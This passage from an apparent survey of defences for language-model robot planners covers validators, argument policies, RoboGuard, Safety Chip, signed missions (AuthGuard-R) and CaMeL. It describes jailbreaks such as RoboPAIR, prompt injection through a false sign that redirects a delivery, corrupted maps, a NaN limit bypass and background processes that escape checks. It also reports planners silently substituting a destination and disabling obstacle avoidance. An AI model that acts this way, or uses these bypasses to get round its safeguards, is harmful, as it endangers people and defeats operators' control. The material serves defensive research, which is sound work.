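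A permitted speed can also be dangerous if someone is standing in front of the robot. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion when the LiDAR detects an obstacle within 0.35 meters. Cardenas and colleagues leave general collision avoidance to other layers, where limits can depend on speed and distance.

### How often models went over the limits

Cardenas and colleagues gave four models ten prompts that pushed them to break the rules, for example by demanding maximum speed. They ran each prompt ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times each on a Unitree Go2 quadruped and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table shows the share of runs in which the validator blocked at least one call.

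| Planner | TurtleBot3 | Go2 | G1 | Median overspeed request on TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 1.22 times the limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 1.28 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 1.44 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 1.57 times |

The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The choice of model clearly affected how often the validator intervened. These rates are much weaker evidence of how secure the boundary is, because an attacker who controls the planner can propose a forbidden call every time.

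Cardenas and colleagues also report that the validator intercepted 100 percent of out-of-policy actions. But they counted those actions from the validator's own log, so the total would omit any command that bypassed the validator. The hostile prompts came from the user, so the results don't show how the models would respond to hostile text on a sign.

Stating the limits in the prompt helped somewhat. When the team left the numbers out of GPT-5.2's prompt but kept enforcing them, its rate on the TurtleBot3 rose from 9 to 12 percent. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14 to 22 percent.

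### Knowing the rules and enforcing them

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, separated the effect of telling a planner the rules from the effect of enforcing them. Their planner writes a plan for a team of robots, and only an orchestrator made of ordinary deterministic code can set a robot in motion. Before each step, the orchestrator checks that:

- the robot has the requested skill;
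- the arguments are valid and keep to what the user asked for;
- the step is the next one in the approved workflow;
- the robot is in a suitable state;
- any value that the step needs from another robot has arrived.

The last check is needed because some information isn't available when the model writes its plan. In one simulated mission, a drone searches for a victim and a rover then drives to the position the drone reports.

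The team compared four versions of the system, all using GPT-5.4-mini, on 20 scenarios. Eight of the scenarios contained deliberate faults, such as an unavailable robot or a corrupted position. The table shows the share of steps that each version sent to a robot despite a fault.

| Version | Drone and rover, simulated | Humanoid and quadruped, mock robots |
|---|---|---|
| Planner has no list of skills | 53% | 94% |
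| Planner has the list | 23% | 29% |
| Planner has the list and the workflow rules | 23% | 26% |
| Same information, and the orchestrator enforces it | 0% | 0% |

Giving the planner the list of skills stopped it from inventing most of its actions, but also giving it the workflow rules made little or no difference. In the simulation, the version without enforcement sent all eight faulty steps, and six moved a robot. One rover kept driving toward a point outside its permitted area until the mission timed out after 300 seconds.

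Different plans could have explained part of the gap, so the team also ran the same set of plans with and without enforcement on the mock robots. Nine of 35 steps were wrongly sent without enforcement, and none with it. This is good evidence that the orchestrator caused the difference.

Better information also made some mistakes harder to spot. When a user asked the robot to take a red cube to a "rooftop helipad" that didn't exist, the planner with no skill list invented a skill. The planner with the full rules chose a real location called "dropoff" instead, without saying so. Every part of that command was valid, but the orchestrator refused it under a rule that a planner may not replace a destination the user named.

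That rule would also stop a planner from swapping Station 101 for Station 103, as long as the orchestrator takes the destination from the operator's request and not from the planner's summary of it. However, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues tested faults but not attacks, and ran only two trials on physical robots. A forged victim position inside the rover's permitted area would presumably pass, since it would look like a valid report from the drone.

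### The trip to Station 103

ROSClaw has no rule about destinations. Its TurtleBot3 policy permits /navigate_to_pose, so if a false notice leads the planner to choose Station 103, the validator approves the call and Nav2 drives the robot there. Cardenas and colleagues suggest adding keep-out zones to the validator, but a zone around Station 103 would also block legitimate deliveries there.

Office software has the same gap. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools a model gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The tool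 was on the allowlist and the account number had the right format. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", but the tools are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because Hardy's token would both name the account and grant the right to change it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw the distinction in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*: "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed."

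Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares the values in each call with lists and limits that the operator set beforehand. It refused the payout because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also blocked all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a prepared test, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its next attempt.

An earlier version of ScopeGate let through one such call, whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"). Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that rejects amounts above a ceiling does not reject it. A speed limit written the same way would also accept NaN. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

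No part of ScopeGate's policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the policy. A fixed list works for a merchant with one payout account, but the hospital robot's destination changes with every errand, so its list would have to contain every station, including 103.

Rules can account for a robot's circumstances without checking whether its actions fit the errand. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base. Static rules caught 59.5 percent of unauthorized actions, while checks that also considered forbidden zones, the setting and human approval caught 96.2 percent. The violations were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The settings were also general, such as a space shared with people, and a robot can obey every rule for such a space and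 still go to the wrong station.

### Rules written for one errand

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) creates a new policy for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For the hospital errand, a rule could allow navigation only when the destination is Pharmacy Desk A or Station 101. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

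A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text can influence it. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hostile instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o as the agent, the first policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 percent.

Some tasks need permissions that can't be listed at the start, so the model may propose policy changes as new information arrives. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the old policy blocked. Progent uses a logic solver to check this for all possible call arguments. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of updates were expansions. Attacks succeeded 1.0 percent of the time when the software approved every expansion automatically, and never when a person reviewed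 the first policy and each expansion.

If the notice led the model to propose replacing Station 101 with Station 103, the new policy would not be longer than the old one but would allow a trip the old one did not. The solver would flag the change, and someone at the pharmacy could call the ward before approving it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to loosen a policy. The solver exposes the loosening but cannot prevent it if the approver always agrees.

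Shi and colleagues treat removing permissions as safe, but this is less true for a delivery robot. The notice could lead the model to delete Station 101 from the policy because the station is supposedly closed. That change would take effect without approval and leave the robot with nowhere to take the medicine, so an attacker could stop the delivery without expanding the robot's permissions.

Progent also depends on an honest and specific request. It doesn't protect against someone who uses a stolen login to order a harmful errand. A request like "take this to the usual ward" is too vague for the model to write a tight rule. Nav2's goals are map coordinates, so the policy would also need a trustworthy map to translate "Station 101" into coordinates.

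The rules cannot express part of the mission. Their conditions apply to the arguments of one call, and a navigation call does not include which package the robot is carrying or whether the robot has picked it up. Adding Station 101 to the policy only after pickup would count as an expansion and need approval. A signed token for each mission could carry these details.

### Actions that never reach the check

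Allowlists and argument policies work only on actions that pass through them. Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass their checks, but the proof assumes that the checks are the only route to the robot. An engineer has to test whether a real installation has another route.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) made such measurements on software agents in *guardscope*. Their tool makes an agent program perform 15 fixed actions and compares the control's log of its decisions with what a sensor recorded in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented, where "prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped it. Before each run, the control must refuse a forbidden test action to show that it is working.

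Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 routes by which an agent can act. By their analysis, a basic gateway in front of the agent's tool servers checks only one of them in every case, and a check built into the agent program covers five in every case. No control outside the kernel covers another five, which include background processes that outlive the call that started them and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler.

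The measurements matched the analysis on the four routes that the 15 actions covered. Together, a gateway and a built-in check checked every tool call but missed eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, also missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some kinds of kernel event.

A control can check an action and still make the wrong decision. ROSClaw's approval of the trip to Station 103 would count as checked. Toyoda and colleagues ran OpenClaw behind a gateway, but they did not test ROSClaw or any robot.

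An equivalent test on a robot would record every command that reaches the motor driver and every goal that reaches Nav2, then match each one to an entry in the validator's log. Any command or goal without an entry would have bypassed the validator. For example, if the same copy of OpenClaw could also run shell commands, it might start a program that keeps publishing to /cmd_vel long after the shell call ends.

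SROS2's topic permissions could block that program, but ROSClaw's validator runs as a plugin to OpenClaw and would first have to move into its own process.

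## A guard that writes and enforces safety rules (RoboGuard)

ROSClaw's speed limit is the same in an empty corridor as in a crowded one. Whether an action is dangerous usually depends on the surroundings, and an engineer writing an allowlist can't know where people will be standing. RoboGuard, from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon, uses a second language model to write rules for the robot's current surroundings and ordinary software to enforce them. Several of the same researchers had already shown that a planner's own refusals gave little protection.

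### What planners would do in 2024

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested a driving model and two robots with RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers chose seven harmful actions for each system and tried each five times. For the driving model, these included running into pedestrians on a crosswalk and driving off a bridge. For the robots, they included blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto someone, and finding the most harmful place to detonate a bomb.

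| System | Attacker's access | Plain request succeeded | RoboPAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia | Everything, including the model's weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The planner and the system's design, but not the lower-level controls | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

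An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a plan for the dangerous action, since no car was involved, whereas the Go2 had to carry out the movements. Choi reported in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the attack reached a 100 percent success rate on all three systems within days.

The automated search was hardly necessary, since two simpler attacks with fixed prompts succeeded in 30 to 35 of 35 tries on every system. The models tested are now old, so these rates don't show how often a current planner would refuse.

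The Go2's planner could call a function that turned off obstacle avoidance. In one attack it did, and the robot would then walk into anything in its path. For the bomb task, the robot walked forward a meter and sat down. Both movements are harmless on their own, so no limit on speed or distance would have stopped them. Robey and colleagues concluded that robots need safeguards that consider context.

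### From general rules to a formula

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues call RoboGuard's second model a "root of trust", a security term for a component that everything else relies on. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives this model a description of the functions the planner can call and a few general rules. In the main tests, the rules were to respect people's privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

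During the task, the model also receives a map that the robot's software builds from its camera and LiDAR. The map lists the regions the robot can drive to, the objects it has recognized, and the connections between them. The model takes the rules one at a time, reasons in writing about how each applies to this map, and writes the resulting constraints as formulas. The model never receives the user's prompt, so a prompt that jailbreaks the planner doesn't reach the guard.

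The formulas are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over a sequence of steps. A simple example is G(!goto(region_1)), which forbids the robot from going to region 1 at any point in the plan. G means "always", ! means "not", and goto(region_1) is true at any step that sends the robot to region 1.

Suppose a patient has fallen in Corridor B of the hospital, and the guard writes G(!goto(corridor_B)), which means the robot must never go there. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. This one has two states, "OK" and "violated", and starts in "OK". The planner proposes goto(lobby) and then goto(corridor_B). The automaton stays in "OK" after the first step but moves to "violated" after the second, and no later action can bring it back. RoboGuard accepts a plan only if the automaton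 finishes in an acceptable state, so it rejects this one.

Temporal logic can also express rules that a list of forbidden places can't. In one test, the guard wrote G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1))), where the arrow means "implies" and F means "eventually". The robot may go to the doorway, but it must then go somewhere else. The automaton rejects a plan that ends at the doorway but accepts it if the planner adds a trip to the lobby. An allowlist that checks one call at a time would treat the doorway step the same way in both plans. The formula has no deadline, so it doesn't limit how long the robot can block the door.

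When a plan fails the safety check, RoboGuard's published algorithm discards the whole plan and returns the safety formulas instead. A robot can satisfy a formula that only forbids things by standing still. The algorithm is therefore cruder than its descriptions suggest. Ravichandran and colleagues say it follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows, and Huang and colleagues write in their survey that it changes unsafe plans minimally.

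### Tests with 70 harmful prompts

Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and ran all 70 in simulations of a small indoor space, a large indoor space, and the outside of an office park. They added and removed regions and objects at random, so the guard had to write new rules for each map. The table shows how often the attack produced an unsafe plan that the robot would have carried out.

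| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether the guard accepted each plan | – | 2.5% |
| The same, and shown the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, and shown the guard's formulas but not the map | – | 3.8% |
| The same, and shown both | – | 5.2% |

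With 210 runs per attack, 2.3 percent is about five unsafe plans and 5.2 percent is about eleven.

The 5.2 percent figure is the most relevant one for a boundary that has to hold against an adversarial planner, but it's probably too low. The attacker could see the guard's formulas but still had to get GPT-4o to write the harmful plan, and had only five rounds to do it. Someone who fully controlled the planner could write the plan directly, and would need only one harmful action that the formulas had missed.

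The guard worked much better when the second model reasoned in writing before producing its formulas. In the office building, RoboPAIR got unsafe plans past the full guard 4.3 percent of the time. Without the reasoning step, the rate rose to 12.8 percent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had no effect on the full guard but increased the rate for the version without reasoning to 25.7 percent. All four versions enforced their formulas in the same way, so the extra failures came from worse formulas.

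On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the guard was off and with none when it was on. The team says the simulations included harder situations than the real building did. In one physical run, the user asked the robot to find a person and drive into them. Nobody was on the map at first, so the guard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, the guard wrote a formula that kept it away from them.

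RoboGuard also allowed all ten harmless tasks, both in simulation and on the real robot. The tasks were fairly simple, such as finding a seat, counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed, and none required approaching a person. In one published example, the guard forbids the robot to enter two regions because there are people in them. A similar formula would keep the hospital robot away from the nurse waiting for the medicine. In a disaster-response test, the robot did successfully go to triage people, but the team had changed the rules for it, and the new set had no general rule against harming anyone.

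### What the theorem proves

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever plan the planner proposes, even if the planner is adversarial. But the proof takes the formulas as given. If the second model writes a bad formula, RoboGuard will still enforce it, and the team acknowledges that safety depends on the formulas matching what the designer meant. They traced RoboGuard's failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. In some tests, for example, the guard had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

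In one published example, the rule about hazardous areas produced a ban on "construction_1", but the region is called "construction_area_1" elsewhere in the example. The mismatch could be a typo in the paper. If the model made the mistake, the ban had no effect, and the area was off limits only because someone was standing in it, which another formula covered.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) compares RoboGuard with the paper's own guard and traces every harmful plan that RoboGuard let through to a wrong formula. In one case, an instruction would have left an oven running with its door open. RoboGuard wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off.

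In their tests, RoboPAIR got past RoboGuard in 5.71 percent of 70 cases, or 10 percent when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. Without that access, the rate was also 10 percent when Gemini-3.1-flash-lite replaced GPT-4o throughout. The team then wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed ordinary chores with one hazard. RoboGuard let the hazard through in 9.28 percent of these and handled only 16.49 percent entirely correctly. Much of the shortfall arises because RoboGuard can only accept or reject everything, so when it rejects the hazard it also rejects the chores.

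One case raises doubts about the comparison. An attacker wanted the robot to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. RoboGuard's model forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and also wrote a formula requiring the detector to end up on the shelf. A model given only general rules and a map has no obvious way to infer that destination. If the attacker's instruction somehow reached the guard in this version, Taheri and colleagues were testing a weaker design than the original.

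Even a correct formula can fail if the plan leaves out part of what the robot will do. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran the unmodified RoboGuard on maps that contained a construction area, and it correctly wrote a formula forbidding the area each time. On one map, the only route to the laboratory ran through the construction area. The planner proposed only goto(laboratory), which the formula permitted, so the automaton found no violation and RoboGuard accepted the plan.

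This happened in two of 14 cases. In two others, the planner listed the construction area as a stop, and RoboGuard blocked the plan. Five safe plans passed. The remaining five cases produced no verdict at all, because the planner wrote its "inspect" command in a format the checker couldn't read. (Under fail-safe defaults, a robot should treat a missing verdict as a refusal.)

GARV replaces each goto with the regions along the route before the check. This works only if the map is accurate and the navigation software follows the checked routes. For a fixed no-go area, a simpler method is to delete the area from the map and compute the shortest route through what is left. This did as well as GARV in all 90 simulated comparisons. The navigation software would need to use the edited map too.

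### Guards that read the request

Because RoboGuard shields its guard from the user's request, the guard can't take the user's intentions into account. If a user asks the robot to deliver a bomb, the guard receives the plan to walk forward and sit down but not the request. It also has no rule against taking medicine to the wrong nurse station, which is safe but unauthorized. Other designs let the guard read the request, which exposes it to whatever an attacker writes there.

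*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of jailbreak. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82.05 percent of unsafe episodes on average. EMBGuard, a model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, missed 33.07 percent when given only the instruction and 64.07 percent when also given the robot's camera image.

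The two guards were closer in how often the harm actually happened, because many plans that got past them failed anyway. The rate was 23.85 percent with RoboGuard, 19.72 percent with the text-only EMBGuard and 47.74 percent with no guard. RoboGuard stepped in during at most 18 percent of episodes, but the rate of harm fell by 24 percentage points, so some of the drop must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs. Still, 23.85 percent is far above the 2.3 percent in RoboGuard's original tests, which involved a mobile robot and a much narrower set of harms than the fires, poisonings and electric shocks tested here.

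Taheri and colleagues built RuleGraph, which goes furthest in relying on language models. It splits the instruction into parts, uses a model to judge each part in the context of the whole, and drops the harmful ones. It then makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans, with a model checking the result at every stage. The model that checks the plans isn't given the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. RuleGraph blocked every attack in both sets of tests, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions, and it handled 83.51 percent of the mixed instructions correctly.

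That is a much better result than RoboGuard's. But as Anderson wrote about tiger teams, a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown. RuleGraph also has no part that would still work if all its models made the same mistake, and Taheri and colleagues say they don't expect it to stop every attack.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues object that constraint checking catches only what somebody thought to check for. In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards in a request. Fixed code then compares the list with a library of known hazards and decides whether to authorize the task, reject it or ask a person. It always refers a hazard that isn't in the library to a person. The robot can therefore respond sensibly to a new hazard, provided the language model notices it.

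### How far the shield reaches

Attackers can target a robot through its sensors as well as through the user's prompt, and RoboGuard's second model reads a map built from sensor data. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures and that preventing them would require separate protection for perception. They tested attackers who could read the map but none who could change it.

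An attacker could weaken the guard's rules by corrupting its map, without sending it any instructions. If a person is missing from the map, the guard has no basis for writing a formula that protects them. It also lacks a basis for a rule about a hazardous area with a harmless name, because it is instructed to use meaningful region names and not to infer much from generic ones. False sensor readings, as in RIPA, could cause either error.

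Text from the robot's surroundings might also reach the guard. The planner's "inspect" function sends a question about an object to a vision-language model and can update the map with the answer. If the object is a printed notice and its wording ends up in the map, the guard receives that wording. A hostile planner could choose which notices to inspect and what to ask about them. Nobody appears to have tested this on RoboGuard. A designer could reduce the risk by letting the guard see only object types from a fixed list and their positions, with no free text.

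Chepuri and Srivastava assume an attacker who can alter scene descriptions as well as control the planner. RoboGuard's theorem still holds against that attacker but offers little protection, because the attacker can influence both the plan and the formulas. The trusted computing base therefore includes the mapping software, GPT-4o and the automaton. Of these, only the automaton is nearly small enough to test completely, as Anderson required.

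A later system from the same group, described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), makes the guard depend even more on what the robot sees. It doesn't use a prebuilt map. A vision-language model uses the camera image to identify safe areas, for example by ruling out the floor around a wet-floor sign, and control software keeps the robot within those areas. The team gives a probabilistic guarantee that allows for hazards the cameras fail to detect, which is a different problem from someone deliberately placing misleading objects in front of the camera.

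### Rules that people check (Safety Chip)

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, Safety Chip, in which people choose the rules. A person states each constraint in English, such as not picking up the pie before the salmon is in the freezer. A language model translates the sentence into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formula before the robot uses it. An automaton then checks each action before the robot takes it. If an action would break a constraint, a language model explains the problem and the planner tries again from that step instead of starting over.

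The team tested Safety Chip on simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each, using GPT-4.

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner doesn't know the constraints | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the planner's prompt, in wording the experts had checked | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip with unchecked formulas | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip with expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% |

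Mistranslated formulas led to violations and stopped the robot from finishing tasks. In a separate test that involved only moving between rooms, 84 percent of runs with unchecked formulas had no violations, and runs with checked formulas again had none.

On a Spot robot with up to ten constraints per task, Safety Chip had no violations. A planner with the same constraints in its prompt avoided violations in only 34 percent of runs. In three further tests where the constraints contradicted the task, Safety Chip stopped, while the planners without it broke the constraints. None of these experiments involved an attacker, but Safety Chip's automaton, like RoboGuard's, doesn't depend on the planner's good behavior.

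RoboGuard skips the expert's check, and its model has a harder job because it must decide what the constraints should be as well as write them down. But RoboGuard can respond to a patient who fell a minute ago. With Safety Chip, somebody would have had to foresee the fall, and the hospital would need staff who can read temporal logic. Safety Chip also depends on accurate information about the state of the world, which Yang and colleagues took from the simulator or from a scan of the room, so a false map could mislead it too.

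A hospital could combine the two approaches. RoboGuard joins its formulas with "and", so a plan has to satisfy every one of them. If staff added a few expert-checked formulas, the second model's formulas could not cancel them. The model could still write a formula that contradicts one of theirs, in which case no plan would pass and the robot would stay where it was.

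## Signed missions the planner cannot change (AuthGuard-R)

A trip to Station 103 harms nobody, so RoboGuard has no reason to write a formula against it. Chepuri and Srivastava designed AuthGuard-R for attacks like this, which they call safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan P hijacks a mission M if

X(P) × SA(P) × (1 − AA(P, M)) = 1.

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, SA is 1 if a safety gate accepts every step, and AA is 1 if the mission authorizes every step. Each is 0 otherwise, so the product X · SA · (1 − AA) is 1 only for a plan that is executable, safe and unauthorized.

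The false notice produces such a plan. The corridor, speed and route to Station 103 are as safe as those to Station 101, so even a perfect safety gate would accept the trip. The same gap lets a planner swap one package for another, or switch on the camera "for verification" when the errand only needs navigation.

In AuthGuard-R, the operator signs a description of the mission before the robot moves. A program outside the planner then compares every proposed action with that description.

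### From a request to a signed mission

The operator starts with an ordinary sentence, which software called a mission compiler turns into a structured mission, possibly with help from a language model. The mission has no authority until it passes fixed format checks and the operator confirms it. If an important field is ambiguous, the compiler must prompt the operator to clarify it. For example, "Bring the package to the office" isn't ready to sign until the operator has identified one package and one office. The confirmation screen should highlight any permission that creates a privacy or physical risk, such as recording video.

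The mission lists the robot's identity, the allowed actions, the approved objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time, and the approvals that risky actions need. It also contains a nonce, a value used only once, so that nobody can replay an old mission.

The operator then signs the mission with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this mission, and changing "101" to "103" afterward makes the signature invalid. The signature covers the structured mission, not the English sentence, which is kept only as an explanation. Like a capability, the signed token grants specific rights and is infeasible to forge without the private key.

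The planner can read about the task and propose ways to do it, but it has no key for signing missions. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator signs a new version of the mission and the old version stops being valid. Chepuri and Srivastava want tests to include both genuine and fake updates, because a defense that rejected every change would stop attackers but also prevent operators from updating missions.

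### Checking the trip to Station 103

Because planners propose actions in several formats, a normalizer first converts each proposal into a fixed schema with fields for the action type, object, starting point, destination, numerical parameters, tool, and source of the information. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the normalizer rejects the action or asks for clarification. It must not substitute the nearest known object for an unknown one.

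The authorization gate verifies the signature and then evaluates

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ.

Each C is one check of action a against mission M, given the robot's state s and the time t. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the action is rejected if any check fails. The table shows the proposal to drive to Station 103, assuming the mission includes a speed limit and requires pickup before delivery.

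| Check | Signed mission | Proposal after the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | This delivery robot | Pass |
| Action | Navigate, carry, sense obstacles | Navigate | Pass |
| Object | The package from Pharmacy Desk A | The same package | Pass |
| Region | Public corridor, Desk A, Station 101 | Public corridor, Station 103 | Fail |
| Limits | Speed up to the signed maximum | Below the maximum | Pass |
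| Time | Before 14:30 | Before 14:30 | Pass |
| State | Package already on board | Package already on board | Pass |
| Provenance | Destination set by the operator or a supervisor | Destination taken from camera text | Fail |

The gate rejects the action and returns a reason code. The robot can then stop and ask the operator what to do.

Provenance rules apply to each field separately. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, and camera text may describe what the camera sees, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change the destination. The planner can therefore respond to a sign saying that a door is closed by taking another approved corridor, but not by choosing another nurse station.

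These labels are harder to apply to a planner's output than they appear in the table. Software outside the model can't always tell which input a proposed destination came from, and a hostile planner could misreport it. In the experiments, the test software assigned the labels. Here the label isn't needed, because the signed mission doesn't include Station 103. But if an operator signs a mission that allows either of two stations, a notice could influence the choice between them, and only a reliable label would reveal that influence.

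A separate safety gate checks the same action, and the controller moves the robot only if both gates accept. Keeping the two decisions apart prevents one corrupted model from interpreting both the mission and the safety rules.

A registry records whether each mission is active, completed or revoked, and which one-time steps the robot has used up. Together with the state conditions, this lets the operator approve delivery "after pickup" in advance. Progent's rules cover single calls and could not express this without a fresh approval. The gate also keeps a log in which each record includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the one before, so changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. An attacker could still replace the entire log, so a trusted service elsewhere has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

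If the gate fails, the robot must not execute the planner's raw output. Chepuri and Srivastava would allow only a few emergency actions approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, or returning to a marked safe position.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

The main theorem covers an attacker who controls the planner and every untrusted input, and who has chosen the contents of other missions the operator signed. The attacker can make the gate accept an unauthorized action only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash. Both are thought infeasible with current cryptography.

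The proof has two cases. If the operator never signed the mission, the attacker must have forged the signature or reused one from another mission with the same hash, which the cryptography prevents. If the operator did sign it, the gate accepts only actions that the mission allows, because the theorem assumes that the policy checker's code has no bugs.

The guarantee for a real robot depends on four conditions:

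- The checker correctly decides whether an action belongs to the mission.
- The normalizer accurately describes what the action will do. If a bug turns two different tool calls into the same schema entry, the gate can approve one and the robot can perform the other.
- The location estimate is right. A robot that is in Room 103 but calculates that it is in Room 101 can pass every check and leave the package in the wrong place.
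- The signing keys stay secret.

Protection against replay also requires that nobody can restore an old copy of the registry, since a finished mission would then become active again.

The trusted computing base is therefore much larger than the gate. It also includes the mission compiler, the key store, the clock, the software that estimates the robot's state, the safety gate and the emergency controller. The core prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python, short enough to review thoroughly. But nobody could test a localization system as completely as Anderson wanted, and false range data like Dorzhiev's might mislead it.

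### What 109 rejections show

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials on two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, both small models that newer ones now outperform. Each trial paired a signed mission with a hostile observation, such as a printed note or an audio transcript. The attacks tried to change the goal, the object, the area, the tools, a numerical limit or the apparent source of an instruction. Half the trials used fixed templates that grew more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the attack after reading the planner's previous response. Each planner faced each kind of attack ten times under each method.

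| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 (83.3%) | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 36 of 36 |

Haiku failed mostly in one category, swapping the object in all ten runs with fixed text and in seven of ten with rewritten text. With fixed text, Qwen failed every run in five of the six categories. Neither model used a forbidden tool.

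The perfect score in the last column is much weaker evidence about AuthGuard-R than the other columns are about the planners. A trial counted as a violation only if the planner proposed an action that changed a protected field of the mission. The gate rejects any action whose protected fields don't match the mission, so any score below 100 percent would have meant a bug. The test shows that the code worked on 109 actions, but not whether signed missions describe what operators want or whether a robot can get its work done under them.

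The evidence on those points is limited. In a separate test, the team wrote eleven unauthorized actions and seven legitimate ones by hand. A safety gate alone accepted all eleven unauthorized actions, but the team had chosen them to be physically safe, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often attackers could exploit it. With both gates on, the prototype rejected all eleven and accepted the seven legitimate actions. None of the tests ran on a robot or in a robot simulator.

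The most informative result came from a mistake in the mission. In an early trial with Claude, the planner proposed returning to base and the gate accepted. The mission was supposed to allow this only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but whoever wrote it had left that condition out. After the team added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The action the gate accepted was not a violation under the formal definition, because the mission permitted it. No score calculated from the mission could therefore have exposed the mistake. Someone had to compare the robot's behavior with the intended mission. At the hospital, the same omission could let a note on the wall send the robot home with the medicine still on board.

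### Keeping the notice away from the plan (CaMeL)

AuthGuard-R rejects a plan after hostile text has corrupted it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced for software agents in 2025, keeps the text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on an earlier two-model design by the programmer Simon Willison, who explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

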